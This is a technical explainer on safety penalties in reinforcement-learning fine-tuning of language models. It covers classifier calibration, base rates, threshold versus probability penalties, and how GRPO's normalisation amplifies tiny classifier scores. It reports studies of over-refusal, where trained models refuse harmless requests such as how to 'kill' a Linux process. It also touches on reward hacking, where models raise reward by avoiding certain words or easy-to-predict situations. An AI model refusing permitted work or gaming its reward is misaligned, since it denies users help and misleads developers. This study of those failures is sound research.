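Training runs end before the model reaches the optimum, so the speed of learning affects the result. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model with one adjustable number per answer, trained to maximise average reward. Each number's update is proportional to the answer's current probability, so rare answers change slowly. If the model chooses between answering and refusing, their equation implies that the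 log odds of refusal change 25 times as fast when refusals are at 50% as when they are at 1%. Refusals could therefore stay near 1% for much of a run and then climb quickly, so a developer who checks early would see little change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, also find that learning is fastest at intermediate probabilities, and that a kind of answer with zero probability at the start never appears.

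For the penalty to increase refusals, the training software must also sample some. With eight answers per prompt and a 1% refusal rate, only 8% of groups contain at least one refusal. In the rest, every answer gets the same penalty, so the penalty does not change the model's behavior. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes this problem in training models to give up on questions they cannot solve. Models tuned for helpfulness refuse so rarely during sampling that rewarding refusals is not enough, so the paper's method adds artificial refusals to the training data. A very helpful reference model may therefore take longer to shift toward refusal than the formula suggests.

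Prohibited answers can be so rare that a training run contains none. Lee and colleagues scored 76,800 answers in each of their main runs. If one in ten thousand had been prohibited, a run would have contained about eight, and the example classifier would have flagged seven of them, along with 768 innocent answers. If only one in a million had been prohibited, there would be a 93% chance that a run contained none, and the penalty would then train the model only on the 768 false flags.

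Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that training directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output. They showed the effect with a small model that completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier's output as the reward. Because the completions were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly any further. When they trained a second model to find low-reward completions and reduced the probability of those too, the total fell much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Ordinary training may therefore leave some rare harmful outputs in place while the penalty continues to affect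 more common innocent text.

Some popular algorithms do not aim at the formula's target. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, normally adds its KL term in a way that biases its updates. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO settles on a different distribution from the one above, partly because it rescales rewards within each group. A model may also be unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when beta is small, this can push training towards a few high-scoring answers instead of the varied mix the formula describes. The exact percentages in this section are therefore illustrations, but the comparison of rewards behind them applies more widely.

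Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt can change its responses to others. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse a request for a fake testimonial video also learns to associate refusal with the request's innocent parts, such as "create a video". To test this, they removed the harmful part from training requests and rewrote what was left into less and less similar versions. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals and ordinary instructions, their model refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant ones, up from 4% and 2%. In a separate run using reinforcement learning with a KL term, refusals also rose sharply on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but stayed at zero on school mathematics problems.

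This kind of spreading can cause over-refusal even when the classifier makes no errors and the formula predicts no over-refusal. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). Lambert cautions against blaming such failures on the training method alone, since the developer's data guidelines and the deployed model's instructions also contribute.

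Generalisation can also reduce real harm. As Zhao and colleagues note, training can make an output less likely without ever sampling it, by making similar outputs less likely. Hundreds of false flags on harmless discussions of poison might therefore make poisoning instructions rarer, even in a run that never produced any. This is more likely when the harmless text closely resembles the instructions, but a closer resemblance is also likely to suppress more of the model's harmless writing about poisons.

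## Is it better to penalise the probability of harm or only scores above a threshold?

Penalising the probability of harm is better if the classifier's score is a true probability for the answers sampled in training. If the score comes from data in which harm was common, this penalty can be thousands of times too large for harmless answers, and it is usually safer to ignore low scores. The table shows how much reward an answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 loses under five forms of penalty at various classifier scores. The weight is 2, as in earlier examples, and the cut-off is 0.5.

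| Form | Reward lost | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | weight if score ≥ cut-off, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Probability | weight × score | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Log-probability | −weight × log(1 − score) | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 4.61 | 13.82 |
| Hinge | weight × max(0, score − cut-off) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
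| Product | helpfulness × score | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The product form sets the reward to helpfulness × (1 − score), much as OpenAI did for GPT-5. This is a probability penalty weighted by the answer's helpfulness. The log-probability form is almost the same as the probability penalty at low scores, but it grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

### The expected cost of an answer

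Suppose the developer sets the penalty weight to the amount of helpfulness that would offset the damage from one prohibited answer. With perfect labels, the developer would subtract the weight from the reward for every prohibited answer and nothing from the others. Without perfect labels, the developer can use a classifier score. If the score is calibrated on the answers sampled in training, one in five answers scored 0.2 is prohibited, so their average damage is 0.2 × weight. The probability penalty subtracts this amount from the reward for each of them. A calibrated score already accounts for the base rate, so this penalty does not neglect it.

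The average calibrated score equals the prevalence. Among 1,000 answers that each score 0.2, 200 are prohibited, and the scores also add up to 200. The same holds at every score, so the sum of all scores equals the number of prohibited answers. In the one-million-answer example, the scores would add up to 100, and the total penalty would be 100 × weight, the same as with perfect labels.

Developers can easily check calibration on a random sample of training answers. If the scores average 0.02 but reviewers find that far fewer than 2% of the answers are prohibited, the scores are not calibrated on that population.

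Innocent answers still carry part of the total penalty. Prohibited answers contribute their number times their average score, and innocent answers contribute the rest, so:

innocent share of the total penalty = 1 − average score of prohibited answers

If the 100 prohibited answers average 0.6, they contribute 60 of the 100 points. The other 40 points are spread over 999,900 permitted answers, an average of 0.00004 each.

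A penalty that falls mostly on innocent answers isn't necessarily flawed. The example classifier, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only outputs "yes" or "no". To calibrate it, the developer would replace "yes" with its precision, 0.0094, and "no" with about 0.000005. Prohibited answers would then score 0.009 on average, and 99% of the penalty would fall on innocent answers. But the total penalty would be 100 × weight, down from 10,094 × weight with a fixed deduction for each flag. With a weight of three times beta, each flagged answer would keep about 97% of its probability, compared with 5% under the fixed deduction.

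Prohibited answers that the classifier flags would also keep 97%, so this penalty would hardly reduce the harm. Cutting flagged answers to 5% would require a weight of about 320 times beta. That weight may be reasonable if the harm is severe enough, but the developer would have to choose it deliberately.

The argument is weaker if the scores are calibrated only overall, because they can still be too high for murder mysteries and too low for disguised instructions. The total penalty is then correct, but too much of it falls on the mysteries and too little on the instructions.

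### Scores from balanced data

Suppose the developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of prohibited and innocent answers, and uses its scores without correcting for the new prevalence. If one answer in ten thousand is prohibited, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.0025%, so the penalty is 8,000 times too large.

At this prevalence, a score from balanced data overstates the probability by a factor of 9,999 × (1 − score) + score. That is about 9,800 at a score of 0.02, 1,000 at 0.9 and 2 at 0.9999, so the answers with the lowest scores get the most exaggerated penalties. Changing the weight cannot fix this. Dividing the weight by 8,000 would make the penalty right at 0.2 but 4,000 times too small at 0.9999, where the answer has about a 50% chance of being prohibited.

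When prohibited answers are rare, the total penalty also shifts onto innocent answers. Suppose that on the balanced set prohibited answers average 0.98 and innocent ones 0.02, so innocent answers account for 2% of the penalty. With the same averages in the one-million-answer example, the 999,900 innocent answers contribute 19,998 points and the 100 prohibited ones contribute 98. Innocent answers now account for 99.5% of the penalty, and the total is about 200 times what perfect labels would give. The effect on the model's behaviour still depends on how much the scores differ among answers to the same prompt.

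Scores from real classifiers are often miscalibrated even before the prevalence changes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that such classifiers tend to be overconfident and are not robust to answers from various language models. Temperature scaling, which divides every score's log odds by a fitted constant, helped when the classifiers classified answers. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot replace a correction for prevalence, which shifts all the log odds by the same amount.

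Lee and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between a judge's scores and the observed frequencies. For their judge, Jev, the gap was 0.014 on a test set of human-labelled answers, compared with about 0.05 for two open classifiers. But 17% of the answers in the test set were harmful. If the gap were still 0.014 where one answer in ten thousand is harmful, it would be 140 times the prevalence.

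### What a threshold protects

A threshold penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers that score below the threshold. With a weight of 2 and a beta of 0.1, a probability penalty makes an answer scored 0.02 a third less likely relative to an equally helpful answer scored 0. If both answers are harmless, there is no good reason for that change.

A threshold also only requires the classifier's scores to rank answers correctly. Correcting the scores without changing their order makes no difference, as long as the developer adjusts the cut-off to match. To set the cut-off, the developer can score a large sample of ordinary training answers, nearly all of them innocent, and pick the score that only one in ten thousand exceeds. This limits the false-positive rate without requiring an estimate of the prevalence or examples of prohibited answers, which is the best reason for a developer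 who doubts the calibration to use a threshold.

Raising the threshold to reduce false positives may leave the classifier catching very little. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on nine sets of prompts or answers. One was a fine-tuned Llama model that reasons in writing before its verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts on average and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold raised to hold false positives to 1%, it caught only 13.8%. It caught 40.0% at the same false-positive rate when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

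The reasoning version did worse because writing out the reasons pushed its scores towards 0 or 1, including those that were wrong. In one case, the classifier first gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. With scores this extreme, a probability penalty behaves much like a threshold penalty, so choosing the gentler formula does little to protect harmless answers.

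A cut-off that works on one population may fail on another. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of safe texts in one test set and 44.1% in another. These sets contain many difficult cases, so the rates on ordinary answers could be much lower. If scores are calibrated on balanced data but only one answer in ten thousand is prohibited, an answer scored 0.5 is no more likely to be prohibited than a random answer. To penalise only answers that are more likely than not to be prohibited, the developer would need a cut-off of about 0.9999.

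A threshold also makes the penalty jump suddenly. Answers scored 0.49 and 0.51 may differ by one word, but their rewards differ by 2. With a beta of 0.1, the optimum formula multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scored answer by almost 500 million. Every answer above the threshold gets the same penalty, so if all the answers the model tries are above it, the penalty doesn't train the model to prefer the mildest.

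Like a threshold penalty, a probability penalty does not rank violations by severity. A score of 0.3 can mean a 30% chance of a serious violation or a near-certain minor one. Yuan and colleagues use intermediate safety scores for borderline, low-severity violations. A developer should not correct these scores for prevalence, because they measure how bad an answer is and have no observed frequency to match.

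### Llama 2's combined reward

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early large-scale reward that used a threshold to choose between two scores. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, where a higher safety score means a safer answer. Its staff also tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. The rule was:

- If the prompt has a safety tag, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
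- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and caught 55% of the unsafe answers. The precision was this high partly because unsafe answers were common in Meta's safety data, making up 44% of all answers. Each example contained two answers to a prompt. Both were unsafe in 35% of the examples, and one was unsafe in another 18%.

If the test set had the same mix, those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. At a prevalence of one in ten thousand, precision would fall from 89% to about 0.1%. Meta's annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts, so the false-positive rate on ordinary answers was probably much lower. But even if it was a hundred times lower, precision would be only about 9%. The prevalence matters here because the cut-off applied to untagged prompts, where unsafe answers are rarest.

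Meta then converted the chosen score to log odds and whitened it, rescaling the rewards to a standard mean and spread. Meta reports that this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL term. The conversion to log odds enlarges the jump in reward at the threshold. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.16 gets log odds of 1.4, while the same answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.8.

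Helpfulness did not count on tagged prompts, which gave the model a reason to refuse that was unrelated to the rarity of prohibited content. According to Lambert, public complaints about over-refusal were most prominent around the release of these chat models. In the combined reward, the tagged prompts and the cut-off are both possible causes, and the complaints are not enough to separate their effects.

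### The log-sigmoid transformation

Another drawback of using log odds as a reward is that they keep growing as an answer goes from safe to slightly safer. Safety scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with a KL weight of 1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a 99.9% chance of being good by 10, relative to one with a 99% chance. Hardly any user would notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

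The goal is the filter described in the previous section, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by its chance of being good. A log-probability penalty with weight beta gives a reward of beta times the logarithm of that chance, and training on this reward produces the filter at the optimum. A larger weight makes the filter stricter by raising the chance to a higher power.

Wang and colleagues still had to find that chance. Reward models that learn from human comparisons usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first. The paper defines a good answer as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. This gives:

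transformed reward = log sigmoid(score − score of the reference answer)

The sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability. With that probability as the reward, the answer with a 99.9% chance of being good gains a factor of only 1.01 over the one with a 99% chance.

Adding two transformed rewards gives the log probability that an answer is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer. In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two measures, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the log odds rates the two answers equally, but adding the transformed rewards treats the first as about 1.8 times as likely as the second to be good on both measures.

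For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". A refusal then has about a 50% chance of being good by this definition, so its reward is about −0.69. No answer can get more than 0, so a perfectly harmless answer scores at most 0.69 above a refusal, while a bad one can score any amount below it. The definition also leaves out prevalence, because it is based on whether people would prefer an answer to a refusal, not on how often such answers break a policy. The transformation therefore stops the model from optimising for tiny gains in log odds, but it does not correct a neglected base rate.

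In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward did better than the raw one at every distance from the reference model. Training on the raw harmlessness reward also led the model to tell users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, which was much less common with the transformed reward. On helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than the raw reward.

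The log-probability penalty protects innocent answers with low scores no better than a probability penalty does. At a score of 0.02 and a weight of 2, both subtract 0.04. The log-probability penalty is far harsher on false positives with high scores. At the same weight, an innocent answer that an overconfident classifier scores at 0.999 loses 13.8, and at a score of exactly 1 the penalty would be infinite. A developer who uses this penalty with an overconfident classifier needs to cap it.

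### Hinges and products

A hinge penalises only the amount by which a score exceeds a threshold, so it neither pushes down low scores nor jumps at the threshold. It was designed for a different problem. Some safety methods give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative costs, and require only that the average stay below zero. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 would pass, because their average is −0.4. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation and prevents it by replacing each negative cost with zero, so making a safe answer even blander brings no further benefit.

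*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies the hinge to the average cost instead, so its penalty starts only when the average passes a limit. This works badly with uncorrected scores. In the one-million-answer example with balanced-data scores, the average score is about 0.02 although the prevalence is 0.0001. If the developer set a limit of 0.001, the true prevalence would be a tenth of the limit, but the average score would be about 20 times the limit. Training could bring the average below the limit only by changing innocent answers, since they contribute 99.5% of the total score.

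Rounding the scores has a similar effect to a hinge with a threshold near zero. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) rounds a refusal classifier's scores to two decimals so that tiny fluctuations do not affect training. A score below 0.005 becomes zero, but a score of 0.02 still counts.

The product form makes refusal less attractive. In the earlier example, where answering had a helpfulness of 0.8 and refusing 0.1, refusing earned more reward under a probability penalty once the answer's score passed 0.35. Under the product form, refusing earns more only when the score is above 0.875. A classifier can therefore make a much larger error before the model gains by refusing a harmless question.

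The product form is just as lenient when the harm is real. If a calibrated score gives the answer a 50% chance of containing poisoning instructions, the answer still earns a reward of 0.4, four times as much as the refusal. The penalty can never exceed the answer's helpfulness, so the developer cannot set a larger one for grave harms.

*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a steeper version for models that read images. A judge rates each answer's helpfulness and risk from 0 to 5, and the reward is helpfulness × 0.35^risk. One point of risk removes 65% of the reward, and two points remove 88%. Ma, Liu and colleagues chose this form partly because subtracting risk can make rewards negative, so that a generic refusal looks good by comparison.

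### What happened in training

Ma and colleagues also trained a version with a linear penalty on the risk rating. When the models described the image before answering, the linear version scored about five percentage points higher on safety and lower on general usefulness. It also refused more often on all four safety benchmarks, including 63.4% against 55.2% on one and 29.6% against 21.7% on another. On two general benchmarks, refusals stayed below 2%. A hinge version gained less safety and also lost usefulness. But Ma and colleagues do not report the penalty weights, and a heavier linear penalty would cause more refusals than a lighter one, so the results may reflect the weights as much as the formulas.

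A broader comparison of reward shapes looks only at helpfulness. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemma model on the same data with each of several transformed rewards. A second language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Win rate after training |
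|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to a range | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of score minus reference score | 70.8% |

The sigmoid reward is the probability that the reward model prefers an answer to a reference answer, so in this experiment a probability worked better than its logarithm. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have upper and lower limits, because very large values destabilise the critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit. The sigmoid's advantage over the raw score was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and which several of the safety experiments described here used. Wang and colleagues also tried many KL weights, while this comparison used only one, and that difference may explain part of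 the disagreement about the log-sigmoid.

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct safety comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same judge in two ways. On harmful prompts, the reward was either one minus the judge's probability of harm, or 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each version had two runs with different random seeds:

| Measure | Before training | Probability reward | Threshold reward |
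|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HarmBench | 28.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 8.0% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 4.8%, 2.8% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 28.7% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |

The probability reward made the model harder to attack, although the difference was small in one seed. The threshold reward led to fewer refusals on XSTest in both seeds, while the two rewards' results overlapped on OR-Bench-Hard. Results also varied a lot within a run. In the second probability run, attack success rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300.

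Part of the difference comes from how often each reward could rank answers. With the threshold, all eight answers got the same reward on 92% of harmful prompts, so the model learned nothing about harm from those prompts. With the probability reward, this happened on 70% to 75% of harmful prompts. The share of answers to harmful prompts that the judge confidently passed but an outside classifier counted as harmful also rose in both threshold runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% in one and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. It fell in both probability runs.

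These runs are evidence that the probability reward is better at catching harm when harm is common, since 40% of the training prompts were harmful. They do not test false positives on ordinary prompts, because Lee and colleagues applied the harm score only to harmful prompts and rewarded the model on all others for not refusing. An innocent answer about household chemicals was therefore not penalised for looking dangerous under either form of the reward.

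## Can tiny scores on innocent answers still drive training?

Tiny scores on innocent answers can still drive training if the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers. With a weight of 2, a probability penalty subtracts only 0.002 from the reward of an answer scored 0.001. But GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, can turn differences that small into full-size updates.

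### How GRPO uses rewards

For each prompt, a training step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. The reward formula gives each answer a number.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero.
5. It adjusts the model so that the tokens of above-average answers become more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, in proportion to the number from step 4.

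That number is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + constant)

The full objective in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also limits how far one update can move a token's probability. It includes the KL term outside the advantage, so the division does not rescale that term.

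Subtracting the average is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it amounts to comparing each answer with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor. The division, however, changes the training objective, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

### Eight innocent answers

Suppose a user asks how to clean an oven, and the model writes eight harmless and equally helpful answers. The classifier scores them 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.008. With a penalty weight of 2, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0046. The answer scored 0.001 is 0.007 above the average reward, so its advantage is 0.007 ÷ 0.0046, or about +1.5. The answer scored 0.008 gets −1.5. Scores from 0.1 to 0.8 would have produced the same advantages, because the reward differences and the standard deviation would both have been 100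 times larger.

Correcting the scores for prevalence does not prevent this. The table leaves out the small constant, and its last row applies the correction for a prevalence of one in ten thousand to the scores from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Scores in the group | Average penalty | Advantage of the lowest-scored answer | Advantage of the highest-scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
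| 0.001 to 0.008 | 0.009 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.8, corrected | 0.00026 | +1.0 | −2.2 |

The correction makes the average penalty about 3,500 times smaller, but it also makes the highest-scored answer's advantage more negative. A developer who carefully calibrated the classifier can therefore lose the benefit in step 4.

Dividing by the spread, 0.0046, weakens the KL term's protection because it multiplies the penalty by about 218 and leaves the KL term unchanged. While the spread stays that small, a KL weight of 0.04 restrains the penalty only as much as a weight of 0.0002 would without the division.

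Vojnovic and Yun derive the extreme case, in which the model chooses between two answers and the group is large. The advantages depend on how likely each answer is and which one has the higher reward, but not on how much higher it is. If the model recommends bleach 90% of the time, answers without bleach get an advantage of +3 and those with it get −0.33, whether recommending bleach raises the score from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.001 to 0.901.

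The effect of these small score differences over a whole run depends on whether they correlate with something in the text. Random differences largely cancel out across groups, but if answers that mention bleach consistently score a little higher, the effects add up.

### When tiny scores stay tiny

Variation in helpfulness can make the penalty's effect on advantages much smaller. If helpfulness in the oven group had a standard deviation of 0.1 and was unrelated to the scores, the standard deviation of the group's rewards would also be about 0.1. The penalty would then separate the highest- and lowest-scored answers by 0.14 in advantage, compared with 3.1 when only the penalty varies.

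This protection disappears when all the answers score equally on the developer's measure of helpfulness. That happens often with pass-or-fail rewards, such as a check on the final answer to a maths problem. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no variation at 44% for groups of eight in their data. Such a group produces no reward-driven update without a penalty, so when a probability penalty is added, the classifier's scores determine that entire update.

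The constant in the denominator helps only if it is large compared with the spread of the rewards, and developers choose very different values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001, while the software in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) defaults to 0.000001. Both are too small to matter in the oven example. If the scores ran from 0.00001 to 0.00008, the larger constant would shrink the advantages from ±1.5 to about ±0.5, and the smaller one would barely change them.

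A threshold penalty avoids the problem for low scores, because if no answer in a group passes the threshold, there are no penalties to enlarge. Exact ties have the same effect, and they were common in Lee and colleagues' runs even with a probability reward. A real classifier may therefore produce fewer small differences than the oven example assumes.

### What experiments have found

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division with a reward model for helpfulness. They describe each reward as a true value plus noise. Since the division gives every group the same total spread, it enlarges the noise most where the true values are close together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers to each, once with the division and once without:

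| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard creative writing, win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The division made little difference on maths problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards, as their explanation predicts. But leaving it out also changes the overall size of the updates, which could account for some of the gain.

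*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates. For a given amount of reward noise, the limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within a group. Suppose that random error in the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.002. If real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise makes up 1% of the variance that GRPO rescales. If the real differences shrink to 0.002, noise makes up half. When the researchers sorted training prompts by reward variance, prompts with almost none still produced substantial updates, but these carried almost no useful information.

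The proof assumes that the noise averages out to zero for any given answer. This fits a judge whose verdict varies from one reading to the next. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score has no noise in this sense, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Its errors are part of the reward that the model can learn, which is worse for innocent content.

Wang's study comes closest to the oven example. It trained Qwen3 models to complete household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. A small extra reward depended on how well the model predicted what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, the main reward is the same for all, and the extra reward supplies most of the variation. Its weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels out. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.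 The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in size, with no trend, and success ended at 1% or less each time. (The advantages could get this large because the software pooled every step of every attempt, up to 200 values.)

Further runs with the 4-billion-parameter model show which ingredients matter:

| Training setup | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
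| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Random rewards with the same variance | 23.4% |

The random rewards did harm but did not cause a collapse. The prediction reward did more damage because the model could raise it by keeping to situations that were easy to predict. A chat model might similarly lower its classifier scores by avoiding certain words. Most of these setups had only one run, but the gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is far too large to be chance variation between runs.

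Li, Jiang and colleagues found a milder outcome when they trained models to recommend films. One of their rewards for a title was the fraction of people answering the request who had suggested it. They show that the division can give a title suggested by one person in 40 the same advantage as a title suggested by all 40. One run went out of control, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally on the same reward once they also controlled the length of its lists. They regard the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case.

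None of these experiments used a safety classifier, and no published work appears to have measured this amplification with one. The arithmetic holds for any group in which only the classifier's score varies. It is unknown how many such groups occur in ordinary safety fine-tuning, or how much innocent content they suppress.

### Normalising each reward separately

Developers who combine several rewards usually add them up before GRPO normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this discards information. For example, if a group has two answers and each can pass up to two tests, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results using the developer's weights, and rescales the sums across the batch of prompts. It did better than GRPO on tool use, maths and coding.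 On tool use, they also tried GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The model learned to make correct calls but not to format them properly, so dropping the division isn't always an improvement.

Liu, Dong and colleagues did not test a penalty for rare harm, but their formula suggests that GDPO would make the amplification worse. Under GRPO, variation in helpfulness protected the innocent answers in the oven group by enlarging the shared standard deviation. Under GDPO, the penalty has its own standard deviation, so its advantages run from +1.5 to −1.5 however much helpfulness varies. With a weight of 2, the penalty would count for twice as much as helpfulness, whereas under GRPO its spread was less than a twentieth of the spread in helpfulness. Rescaling across the batch would not restore the balance, because it divides both parts by the same number.

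The developer could choose a much smaller weight, which under GDPO does weaken the penalty on innocent answers, but it would weaken the penalty on real violations by the same proportion. If a violation scores 0.99 and the other seven answers in its group score 0, the violation's advantage from the penalty is −2.6 times the weight. The innocent oven answer, which scored 0.008, gets −1.5 times the weight. The violation's score is more than 120 times the oven answer's, but its negative advantage is less than twice as large.

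Wang also tried normalising the prediction reward separately. Training did not collapse, but in two runs the models succeeded in 27.9% and 32.1% of final test games, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the prediction reward.

### Why a heavier penalty stops helping

The same division that enlarges tiny penalties also limits large ones. Suppose a group has G equally helpful answers, and one loses an amount P while the others lose nothing. The penalised answer's reward is P × (G − 1) ÷ G below the average, and the standard deviation is P × √(G − 1) ÷ G. Dividing the first by the second cancels P and leaves an advantage of −√(G − 1). For eight answers this is about −2.6, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 100. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed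 √(G − 1) in size, whether positive or negative.

When helpfulness varies too, a heavier penalty helps at first and then levels off. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, prove that the advantage approaches the same limit. In this table, one of eight answers is penalised, its helpfulness is average, and that of the other seven has a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Penalty | Advantage of the penalised answer | Effect on advantage of 0.1 more helpfulness |
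|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | −2.3 | 0.53 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −2.6 | 0.15 |
| 20 | −2.6 | 0.015 |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 makes the penalized answer's advantage only 1% more negative, but it nearly erases the effect of differences in helpfulness among the other seven answers. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) describe this side effect in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. All the rewards share one denominator, so changing the weight of one also changes how much the others count.

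The limit grows with group size, reaching −5.6 for 32 answers, and shrinks when a group contains more violations. With two violations among eight answers, each violation gets about −1.7. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, penalties four and eight times heavier left most of the harm in place.

The limit also applies to false positives, so an innocent answer that is the only one flagged in its group gets the same −2.6 as a real violation. Replacing each flag with the example classifier's precision of 0.0094, which made the penalty fair in the previous section, changes nothing when a group's answers are equally helpful, because the division cancels that factor too. If that classifier's mistakes fall at random, about one in 13 groups of eight contains a false positive, while one in 1,250 contains a prohibited answer. The division also leaves the penalty's weight with almost no influence on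 how training treats prohibited or innocent answers. Without it, a developer could at least make up for the rarity of the harm with a very heavy penalty, knowing how much that would penalize innocent answers.

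## Which classifier mistakes does the model learn, and what innocent content is lost?

A language model learns the classifier mistakes that depend on something it can change in its answers, such as a word, a format or a dialect. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent answers at random, the model cannot avoid the false flags by changing what it writes about, and they mostly slow training. If the same number of false flags falls on answers that mention bleach, the model can raise its reward by not mentioning bleach.

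### Random errors mostly cancel

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is really prohibited, and on nothing else in the prompt or the answer. Suppose the example classifier, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, makes only random errors, and each flag costs 2 points of reward. Innocent answers then lose 0.02 on average and prohibited answers lose 1.90. GRPO and similar algorithms subtract the group's average reward, which removes any loss that all the answers share. Only the difference of 1.88 affects training:

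average disadvantage of a prohibited answer = weight × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Raising the false-positive rate twentyfold, to 20%, would shrink the difference by only a fifth, to 1.50.

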